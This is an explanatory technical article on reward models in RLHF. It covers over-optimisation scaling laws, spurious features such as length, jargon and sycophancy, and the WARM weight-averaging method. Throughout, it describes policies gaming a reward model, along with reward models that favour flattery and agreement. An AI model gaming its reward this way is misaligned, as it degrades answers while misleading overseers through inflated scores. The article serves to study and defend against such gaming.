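# Making reward models robust to spurious features: weight averaging, data augmentation, adversarial training and retraining

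## How reward models are trained and how policies exploit them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers use it in place of human judgement in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because people could not grade every response by hand during training. The language model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

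Good answers in a reward model's training data tend to share features that did not make them good, such as extra length or bullet points. A reward model that relies on these spurious features will reward a policy for producing them. Past a certain point in the policy's training, the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers have tried four main changes to the standard procedure: averaging the weights of several reward models, adding training pairs that separate the feature from the preference, training on bad responses that an attacking policy has found, and retraining on fresh samples from the policy.

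### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response an annotator (a person or another language model) preferred. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model that already follows instructions. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

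A label records which response won but not by how much, so training needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the model's probability that A wins is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator preferred A, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the annotator preferred B, it is −log 0.31, about 1.17. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, and the size of each pair's gradient with respect to the score gap is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong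 outcome, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same probability of 0.69, so a single score means nothing on its own. The formula also leaves out the annotator's reasons. If the longer response won in most of the pairs, a network that adds points for length will lower its loss, even if annotators preferred those responses for other reasons.

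### Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy draws N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The kept responses follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary output. The standard measure of this difference is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. For best-of-N, it is about log N − (N−1)/N. Keeping the best of 16 gives 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. Each further nat requires almost three times as many samples, so the method searches close to the original policy.

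Reinforcement learning can travel much further, because each update starts from the policy that the last update produced. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). To hold the policy near its starting point, developers subtract a KL penalty from the score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity to maximise as

r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

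where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y | x) the probability that the current policy gives to the response, and π₀(y | x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become a hundred times more likely than it was at the start costs 4.6β. With β at 0.05, the value that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues used in *RewardBench 2* (2025), that is 0.23 points. The ideal policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so at the same setting a lead of one point in score would multiply a response's odds by e^20, nearly 500 million. The penalty slows the drift. It leaves plenty of room for a response that the reward model badly overrates.

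Much current training needs no learned reward model. Where a mathematics problem has a known answer, or code has unit tests, a program can check the result. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with fixed rules for accuracy and format. Learned reward models are still used where no such check exists or where checking only the final answer gives too little guidance. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for them in reasoning: choosing among candidate answers when a user asks a question, filtering model-written training data, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. Work from the second half of 2026 still treats them as a normal part of training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes post-training as typically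 involving a learned proxy for user preferences, whether explicit or implicit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names reward hacking among the central concerns of RLHF, and *CriticHack* (2026) studies visual reward models that train robot policies.

### Over-optimisation and the gold-reward design

Detecting when a policy starts to exploit its reward model requires knowing the true quality of its responses at many points during optimisation, and human labels for all of them would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team used 90,000 of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,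 then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy has to be smaller than the gold model for the setup to resemble learning from human preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a study of combining several reward models' scores, explains that the difference in size imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

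At first both scores rise. Then the gold score flattens and falls while the proxy score continues upward, and this stage is what the term over-optimisation refers to. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much optimisation initially improves the gold score, and β (unrelated to the penalty coefficient) measures how quickly the gains erode. In the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times that at the peak. The team chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 before running the experiment up to N = 60,000, so its fit at larger N was a prediction.

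The gold score declined more slowly when the proxy reward model was larger. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Making four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference, but using four times as much data gave substantially better results. A larger policy (6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion) gained less from optimisation, having started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

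In these experiments, strengthening the KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty just made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, a higher peak has to come from a better reward model.

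Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They argue that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. By this formula, more optimisation helps until K reaches log M, after which the number of comparisons limits the gain. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The results at that size therefore show that returns diminish steeply, but they are weaker evidence for the exact form. The experiments used best-of-N and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

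The gold-reward design can miss some problems, which matters when judging any remedy tested with it. Gao and colleagues note that reward models' errors may correlate substantially. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, longer answers will look like real progress on both curves. The design also leaves out any mismatch between annotators' labels and what people want. A single quality curve can also hide a specific failure. *CriticHack* examines cases where a robot's task success rises under optimisation while one such failure also increases.

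### Drift and noisy labels

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) identifies drift as one of two conditions that make the exploitation possible. The preference pairs are a fixed collection, often sampled from the starting policy, and as training proceeds the policy produces responses unlike any in it. A rule that held in the collection can fail on these new responses. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy moves to lengths where adding more no longer improves the answer. Wolf and colleagues add that reward models are poorly calibrated at the high end of their range, which is where optimisation takes the policy. Ramé and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which reward models tend to give more extreme scores to unfamiliar responses, and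 those scores pull the policy further from the training data.

The other condition is noise in the labels. Ramé and colleagues report that labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement is honest difference of opinion, but tired or hurried labellers also fall back on simple criteria, which Ramé and colleagues list as length, bullet points and politeness.

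These habits do more harm than random error of the same size. In one set of experiments, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The peak gold score still followed the same slow growth, with only a slightly looser fit. As more data of the same kind accumulate, random flips partly cancel, but the reward model learns a preference that many labellers share, such as one for bullet points, more reliably.

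A result from Gao and colleagues also suggests that random error cannot explain the falling half of the curve. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point in gold score. That fraction is the variance of the gold score divided by the sum of the two variances, so it is two thirds when the noise has half as much variance as the gold score. On average, the gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to reward models failing outside their training distribution.

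The theory in Aouad and colleagues' paper supports the same conclusion. Their proofs use an ideal proxy that gives every response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response that appears in no comparison gets the average score. Under such a proxy, the expected gold score can level off but cannot fall. Trained networks instead extrapolate, and they will give a very high score to a kind of response that no annotator saw because it shares some feature with responses that annotators preferred.

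### What RewardBench measures

Developers mostly compare reward models by their accuracy on fixed pairs of responses. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used test of this kind. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with a checkable reason for the choice, such as a factual error or a code bug in the rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately and is correct if the chosen one scores higher. Random guessing gets 50%. The items cover chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning, and the overall score also includes older preference test sets at half weight.

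Such a test can expose a shortcut if someone thought to include pairs that target it. One subset pairs a correct response with a response to a similar but different prompt. Starling-RM-34B, which came fifth among the open models with 81.4 overall, scored the right response higher in only 31.3% of these pairs. That is well below chance, so something about the wrong responses was raising their scores.

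The accuracy figure doesn't account for the search that a policy or a best-of-N sampler carries out. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF the reward model scores only responses from the current policy, which may differ substantially from those in a benchmark. Rare errors are also a problem. A reward model might rank everything correctly except for one response in a thousand, to which it gives an absurdly high score. About two random pairs in a thousand contain such a response, so accuracy drops by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-16 would return one of these responses 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common with every update, so the policy could end up producing almost only these responses.

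The link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it is uneven. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation, and reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. Malik and colleagues built a harder successor to RewardBench, in which the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four in most categories. When they used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, benchmark score and task performance had a correlation of 0.87. They also trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores identified the poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some high scorers did little to improve the policy. Policy performance fell most when the reward model was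 built from a different fine-tuned model than the policy (for example, a version of Llama Instruct when the policy started from Tulu 3). It also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used in PPO.

Both results come from fairly mild optimisation. Best-of-16 sampling reaches 1.8 nats of KL divergence, a small part of the range over which Gao and colleagues traced their curves. For PPO, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each policy, which makes sense for getting a good model but leaves out any later decline.

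## What makes a feature of a response spurious

The examples of spurious features so far have been length and bullet points, but a longer answer is sometimes better, and some answers need a list. We need a definition that works for any feature to decide whether a reward model is right to reward it.

### The definition

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, divide the attributes of an answer into two groups. Causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, determine how good the answer is for its prompt. Spurious attributes go along with preference in the training data without determining quality. With Q for the prompt, C(A) and S(A) for the causal and spurious attributes of answer A, and R* for the true reward, the definition is

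R* = f(Q, C(A)), so that R* ⟂ S(A) | Q, C(A)

The symbol ⟂ stands for independence. Given the prompt and the causal attributes, S(A) adds no information about quality. Careful writers tend to write more, so length may predict quality well across a whole dataset and still be spurious in this sense.

Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the link from causal attributes to reward would still hold if researchers repeated the data collection with other labellers or another source of answers. The link between length and accuracy might not hold, and a policy in training is a new source of answers.

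Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a definition closer to something measurable. They fix a list of features and call one spurious if the expected true reward, given the prompt and the other listed features, does not change with it. The result holds only for the set of responses used to check it, and it can change when the list changes. The check also requires responses that differ in one feature and match in all the others, which may not exist. For instance, a five-word answer has little room for exclamation marks, so one cannot vary their number freely while holding length constant.

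### Noise, small preferences and labellers' biases

Label noise is a property of the labels. A labeller who sometimes clicks the wrong button at random favours no feature of the responses. Labellers can also disagree honestly. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses under a shared rubric and agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks.

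A real but minor preference is harder to tell from a shortcut. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. A second rewrite produced the comparison answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The tested models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people mostly chose it too, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs. Training reward models against list formatting raised disagreement on these pairs from 12.6% to 17.3%. A reward model can still give a real preference too much weight, which a policy can exploit, but the remedy is to reduce that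 weight rather than set it to zero.

Labellers also have biases. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the verbosity of trained policies to human raters' preference for longer responses. *BA-DPO* (2026) models this kind of bias as an amount that each annotator adds to a response's value for some attribute. A reward model that learns the bias predicts the labels correctly, so whether the feature is spurious depends on what R* stands for. A bias that annotators share is spurious if R* is quality, but not if R* is whatever annotators choose. Defining R* as quality is more useful here, since developers want good answers and use labels as evidence of them.

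### Four hard cases

Suppose a user asks which medicines interact with a certain drug, and there are six. A complete answer needs more words than one that names two. Completeness is a causal attribute here, but length is still spurious because extra words add nothing when two answers are equally complete. If the reward model cannot recognise completeness, however, length may be the best available sign of it. Lamparth and colleagues call such features partially informative, and their own definition will usually count length as relevant to quality.

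Penalising a partially informative feature can make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a reward penalty for each token. As they raised the penalty, mean response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged. The team concludes that the optimisation pressure moved from length to confident wording. Some of the lost accuracy might also come from shorter answers leaving out useful working.

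Formatting that helps in some tasks but not others is an easier case, because whether a feature is spurious is defined relative to the prompt. Numbered steps improve installation instructions but not a letter of condolence. The causal attribute is a layout that suits the request, so a reward model that gives bullet points a fixed bonus is using a shortcut. Tests that pool all prompts can miss this error. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction for length, which cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, the four strongest of the five reward models tended to score longer answers lower after the correction, and for three of those four the correlation was stronger than before.

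The definition does not apply directly to agreement with a user who is right. If the user says that 7 × 8 is 56, every correct answer agrees, so agreement cannot vary while the prompt and correctness stay fixed. To find out whether a reward model favours agreement as such, a tester has to vary the user's claim. Flattery does not have this problem, because one can add "what an insightful question" to any answer without changing its content.

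*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how a user's suggested answer affects five reward models, including the one then leading RewardBench 2. The test used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. When the user suggested the right answer, they preferred it in 60% to 99.6% of cases. One model from the Allen Institute for AI agreed with right users almost always and with wrong users 58% of the time, a clear sign of an agreement shortcut. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, is harder to interpret. It agreed with the user about 60% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so a correct hint switched it from a correct answer to a wrong one in about 40% of cases. Some of its apparent sycophancy may therefore be instability.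 Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the direction for agreement from the reward models' internal activations, but could not reduce agreement with wrong users without losing helpful agreement or making something else worse.

The last case is a cue that labellers prefer but would reject on reflection. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the labeller was a language model, Gemma, which chose between responses under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. If R* follows the constitution, the cue is spurious, but a test that treats the labeller's choices as the truth will not find it. The same limitation applies to human votes. The procedure in *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model disagrees with the human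 preference and if editing the responses in both directions confirms what drives the score. The first condition discards cases in which the voters share the reward model's bias.

### Why a small shortcut matters

Consider an invented reward model, purely as an illustration:

reward = 1.0 × quality + 0.3 × length

Both features are measured in standard deviations, and in ordinary responses they are independent and normally distributed. This reward model ranks about 91% of random pairs correctly. When one response is one standard deviation better than the other, it misranks about 1% of pairs.

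A policy that adds four standard deviations of length gains 1.2 points of reward without improving its answers. To gain as much through quality, it would have to raise a median answer to about the 88th percentile. Only about one ordinary response in 30,000 is that long, so the problem would barely affect benchmark accuracy. Adding words is also much easier than becoming more accurate.

### Shortcuts measured in recent reward models

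Chatbot Arena is a site where users vote between two models' answers. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected pairs from it in which the voter chose the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. Five public reward models agreed with the voter in only 20% to 51% of these pairs. Selecting pairs this way exaggerates the bias somewhat, because votes are noisy. If longer answers are usually better, some of these voters chose wrongly, which could pull even an unbiased reward model below 50%. On RM-Bench-Hard, which does not depend on users' votes and where the correct answer has the plainer style, the same five models scored between 45% and 60%, still close to guessing.

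Reward models can be biased either for or against longer responses. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to an average of 477. The DeBERTa model could barely tell the correct answers from wrong ones before padding, but strongly favoured them afterwards. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised the padding and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

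Confident wording also raises scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) took prompts that contained a user's bias and, for each one, compared the scores of 64 responses that agreed with the bias and 64 that corrected it. On some prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average, and the share of such prompts was similar across benchmarks and types of reward model.

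Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that reward models can amplify a slight bias in their training labels. In the data used to train their reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, labellers chose that answer 54.4% of the time. On the controlled pairs, the trained reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the jargon cases. Across all five features, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The comparison is imperfect because people may notice a feature more when a rewrite has isolated it than when it appears in ordinary data.

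Researchers have measured some shortcuts that few people would have thought to look for. Fein and colleagues found that the position of an answer in a list of options changed reward models' accuracy by 2% to 28%. To gauge how closely a response matched a particular language model's style, they also measured how much more probable the response was under that model than under a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

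### From the ideal definition to working ones

Nobody can observe R* or list every causal attribute, so each practical method replaces the ideal definition with something a program can check. The most direct replacement is a list of known cues. *ODIN* uses one cue, length, and gives it a separate output in the reward model during training. Developers discard that output before they train the policy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses five style features, including character count and paragraph count.

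PRISM, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, introduced, handles several named cues at once. For each cue j, a simple rule such as a word count, or a detector based on a language model, gives a numerical description Φⱼ of the response. The loss for the reward model becomes

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ corr(r, Φⱼ)²

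where σ is the Bradley–Terry function that turns a score gap into a probability. K is close to 1 when the two responses are alike on the listed cues and close to 0 when they differ widely. Subtracting it gives more weight to pairs in which the cues cannot explain the label. The second term penalises any correlation, within a training batch, between the reward and a listed cue. That includes honest correlation: if the longer answers in a batch are better because they are more complete, the penalty still pushes the reward away from length. A cue that nobody listed has no Φⱼ and escapes both terms. *BA-DPO* reports an example of the same limitation, in which correcting the labels for length left a second biased attribute in place.

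The methods in the following sections try to avoid naming the cues. Each has its own working definition of what counts as spurious:

- For weight averaging, it is a feature that only some training runs learn.
- For training on mismatched prompts and responses, it is a feature that does not depend on the prompt.
- For training on rewrites, it is a feature that changes when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning.
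- For Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, it is whatever does not appear on a list of causal attributes that a language model draws up.
- For adversarial training, the sign of a shortcut is a response on which reward models disagree.
- For retraining on fresh samples, it is a type of response that was absent from the training data.

None of these definitions is equivalent to independence from R* given the prompt and the causal attributes, so we should check which shortcuts each method's definition misses.

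## Averaging the weights of several reward models

Two reward models trained identically except for the order of their preference pairs will agree on most ordinary responses but less often on unusual ones, so one may overrate a response that the other scores correctly. A prediction ensemble takes advantage of this by having several reward models score each response and giving the policy the mean score. In January 2024, Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores, a method they called WARM (weight averaged reward models). This produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

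Researchers hope that accidental patterns differ from one training run to the next, so that averaging the weights weakens these patterns and keeps what the runs have in common.

### How WARM builds the average

The procedure starts by fine-tuning one pre-trained language model on good example responses. The next step, called linear probing, is to add the output layer that produces the score and train only that layer. Without this step, the randomly initialised layer would send large, arbitrary gradients through the network early in training and distort the features it had already learned. Every reward model in the set starts with the same probed layer.

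The team then fine-tunes M reward models on the same preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The runs differ in four ways:

- the order of the preference pairs
- the learning rate (0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001)
- the dropout rate, which is the share of units that training switches off at random (5% or 10%)
- the checkpoint from which the run starts, taken after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of the earlier fine-tuning on example responses.

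These differences are deliberately small because averaging needs runs that have learned somewhat different things but fails if their weights move too far apart.

Finally, each parameter of the merged model is the mean of that parameter over the M runs:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

If a parameter ends up at 0.30, 0.34 and 0.29 in three runs, it is 0.31 in the merged model. Training takes M times as much compute as for a single reward model, although the runs can proceed in parallel on separate machines. During policy training, WARM keeps only one network in memory and scores each response once, while an ensemble of six keeps six networks in memory and scores each response six times.

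Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging several checkpoints from a single run, which takes less compute. This improved accuracy less, because early checkpoints were worse reward models and late ones were too similar to each other.

### Why averaging the weights works at all

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks doesn't work, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. If unit 5 responds to length and unit 9 to politeness in one network, and these are swapped in the other, then averaging gives two units that each respond to a mix of both. Starting from the same pre-trained model avoids this problem because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so unit 5 still responds to roughly the same feature in every run.

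The property that WARM relies on is called linear mode connectivity. For two reward models with weights φ₁ and φ₂, and any λ between 0 and 1, it requires that

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) · Acc(φ₁) + λ · Acc(φ₂)

where Acc is the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. In words, a network anywhere on the straight line between the two sets of weights is at least as accurate as the corresponding mix of their accuracies. Researchers had already observed this in fine-tuned image classifiers. It fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they share the same random initialisation.

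Ramé and colleagues tested the inequality on reward models that score summaries of Reddit posts. The training summaries came from variants of GPT-3. The test set was 92,000 comparisons between summaries from a different family of models, PaLM, some only pre-trained and some already trained with RLHF. The inequality held for the pairs of reward models they examined, and the gain was larger when the two runs differed more. The gains were small, though, with all accuracies in this test between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

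A short calculation explains why the merged network behaves like an ensemble. Let φ̄ be the mean of the weights and δᵢ the difference between run i and that mean. If the differences are small, the score from run i is approximately

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄) · δᵢ

The differences add up to zero, so averaging the scores over all runs removes the second term and leaves r(φ̄). The merged model's score therefore equals the ensemble's mean score, up to terms that depend on the squares of the differences. On the 92,000 comparisons, the accuracy curves for the two methods nearly coincide.

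WARM thus inherits the main benefit of an ensemble, which is that independent errors partly cancel. If each reward model's error on a response has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the error of the mean has variance

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

Averaging six models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a sixth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 58% of its original value, and adding more models can't bring it below half. A shortcut that every run learns produces errors with a correlation close to 1, so averaging barely reduces them.

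### Swapped labels and memorisation

The merged model was slightly more accurate than the ensemble on unfamiliar summaries, which the calculation above can't explain. To find out where the two differ, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, trained new reward models on the damaged data, and compared weight averaging with ensembling, two models at a time.

The merged model agreed with the wrong label less often than the ensemble did on training pairs with swapped labels, but it was also slightly less accurate on training pairs with correct labels. It was about as good as the ensemble or better on held-out pairs from the same source, and better on the out-of-distribution comparisons. Ramé and colleagues conclude that weight averaging memorises less of the training data and generalises better. Across all the reward models and subsets they tested, the merged model's accuracy ranged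 from about six percentage points below the ensemble's to about two above it.

Averaging just two reward models removed only a small part of the memorisation. A reward model that ranks 77% of new pairs correctly and has not memorised any training pairs should agree with only about 23% of swapped labels. The two reward models that the paper examines most closely agreed with between about 45% and 49%, whether used singly, as an ensemble or merged.

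Weight averaging weakens whatever differs between runs, so it suits random errors like the swapped labels, which each run memorises differently. Every run would learn a habit that labellers share, so averaging would not weaken it in the same way.

### Why rare features lose weight

Ramé and colleagues explain the result by analysing a much simplified reward model. It has a selector, which picks out features of the response, and an output layer, which gives each feature a weight. In each training run, the network learns feature j with probability pⱼ. If it does, the selector and the output weight for that feature are both 1, and otherwise both are 0. The feature's contribution to the score is the product of its selector, its output weight and the strength of its signal, which we can set to 1.

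An ensemble multiplies each run's selector by that same run's output weight, then averages the products. The product is 1 in the runs that learned the feature and 0 in the others, so with many runs the mean contribution is p.

Weight averaging takes the mean of the selectors and the mean of the output weights, then multiplies the two. If a fraction p of the runs learned a feature, both means equal p, so the feature gets a weight of p² in the merged network, compared with p in the ensemble. For example, if two runs out of ten learned the feature, its weight is 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the merged network.

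Consider three features of a summary. Suppose every run learns to favour length, 90% of runs learn to check whether the summary is faithful to the post, and 20% of runs pick up a stock phrase that happened to occur in some mislabelled pairs. The probabilities are invented, but they show what the formula does. For a finite number of runs, the same model gives an expected weight of p² + p(1 − p)/M:

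| Feature | Ensemble | Average of 2 runs | Average of 6 runs | Average of very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (p = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness (p = 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.825 | 0.81 |
| Stock phrase (p = 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.067 | 0.04 |

The stock phrase loses nearly all its weight, as Ramé and colleagues wanted. But length goes from 1.11 times the weight of faithfulness in the ensemble to 1.23 times in the average of very many runs, and its share of the total weight rises from 48% to 54%. So by this theory, averaging the weights makes the reward model rely more on a shortcut that every run learns than an ensemble of the same runs would.

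The ensemble's weight exceeds the merged model's weight by p − p² = p(1 − p), which is the variance of the selector across runs. Weight averaging therefore lowers a feature's weight to the extent that runs differ on it, regardless of whether the feature makes a response better.

### What the derivation assumes

The simplified model has no spurious features in the sense of the previous section. Every feature in it predicts the label almost perfectly, and features differ only in how likely a run is to learn them. Treating rarely learned features as spurious requires assuming that the features every run learns are the ones that make a response good. Ramé and colleagues support this assumption with an analogy to research on invariance, which looks for relationships that hold across several environments, such as images from different hospitals, because causal relationships should hold in all of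 them. I think the analogy is weak. The runs in WARM all train on the same preference pairs, labelled in the same way, so they can all learn a pattern just because it is in the data.

The derivation also assumes that each run learns a feature either fully or not at all. Real reward models can learn a feature weakly, and the shortcuts in the previous section are often learned this way. For example, every model might give a modest bonus for jargon. If all runs give a feature the same modest weight, there is no variance between runs, and averaging leaves the bonus unchanged.

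Another assumption is that the features are orthogonal, which removes every term in which one feature's output weight acts on another feature's signal. The simplified model therefore can't represent a run that uses length in place of completeness.

For a network with L layers instead of two, Ramé and colleagues suggest that the weight becomes p to the power L. This formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size. With 32 layers, a feature that 90% of runs learn would keep only 3% of its weight, and the merged model would lose much of what makes it useful. In fact, the merged model is almost as accurate as the ensemble, probably because the runs start from the same pre-trained network and stay close to it, so most layers do nearly the same thing in all of them.

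The expected weight also depends on the number of runs. The p² result holds in the limit of infinitely many runs, but the swapped-label comparisons used two. As the table shows, with two runs a feature with p = 0.2 would keep an expected weight of 0.12, three times the limiting value.

### The summarisation experiments

The main experiments test whether a policy trained against the merged reward model writes better summaries. Ramé and colleagues had a large language model, PaLM-L, reason step by step and then label the preference pairs. They ran it on each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. They then trained ten small reward models on these labels and ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000 comparisons. WARM with M = 6, for example, averages the weights of the six most accurate models.

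The paper uses two measures of quality in place of human judgement. The first is a gold-style score from a larger reward model with separate pre-training, called the control reward. The second is a win rate, for which PaLM-L itself chooses between two summaries.

For best-of-N sampling, the team drew up to 1,000 summaries per post from one policy and up to 8 from another. On the control reward, WARM with two models beat both the ensemble of the same two models and the two best single reward models, and WARM with six did better still. PaLM-L preferred WARM's selections to randomly chosen summaries up to 92.5% of the time. In one of the experiments, the single reward model with the second-highest benchmark accuracy selected better summaries than the one with the highest.

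For reinforcement learning, the team used a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. The control reward rose and then collapsed during training, as is usual with over-optimisation. With WARM, the peak was higher and the collapse came later. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with M = 6 won 99.8% of comparisons against the model it had started from. It won 79.4% against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model.

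Averaging all ten reward models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four models were less accurate. They also found that WARM works best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model does, since the policy can move further from its starting point before its summaries get worse.

It is less certain how much of this is due to averaging weights in particular. To save resources, the team trained policies with ensembles of only two reward models. With two models each, WARM beat the ensemble. The gap was larger between WARM with six models and an ensemble of two, but that comparison combines the effect of the method with the effect of having more models, and these experiments don't show how an ensemble of six would have done.

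A bigger problem is that PaLM-L both produced the training labels and judged which policy won. If PaLM-L favours longer summaries regardless of their content, a policy that learns to write them will win. The 79.4% win rate is good evidence that WARM tracks PaLM-L's choices better than a single reward model does, but it can't reveal a shortcut in the labels themselves. The control reward did detect the collapse, but like any gold model it may share the bias, so it is only a partial check.

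In another best-of-N test, the team followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used the control reward model to label the training data. WARM still did better, which makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of PaLM-L. However, the same model again both labelled the training data and judged the outputs.

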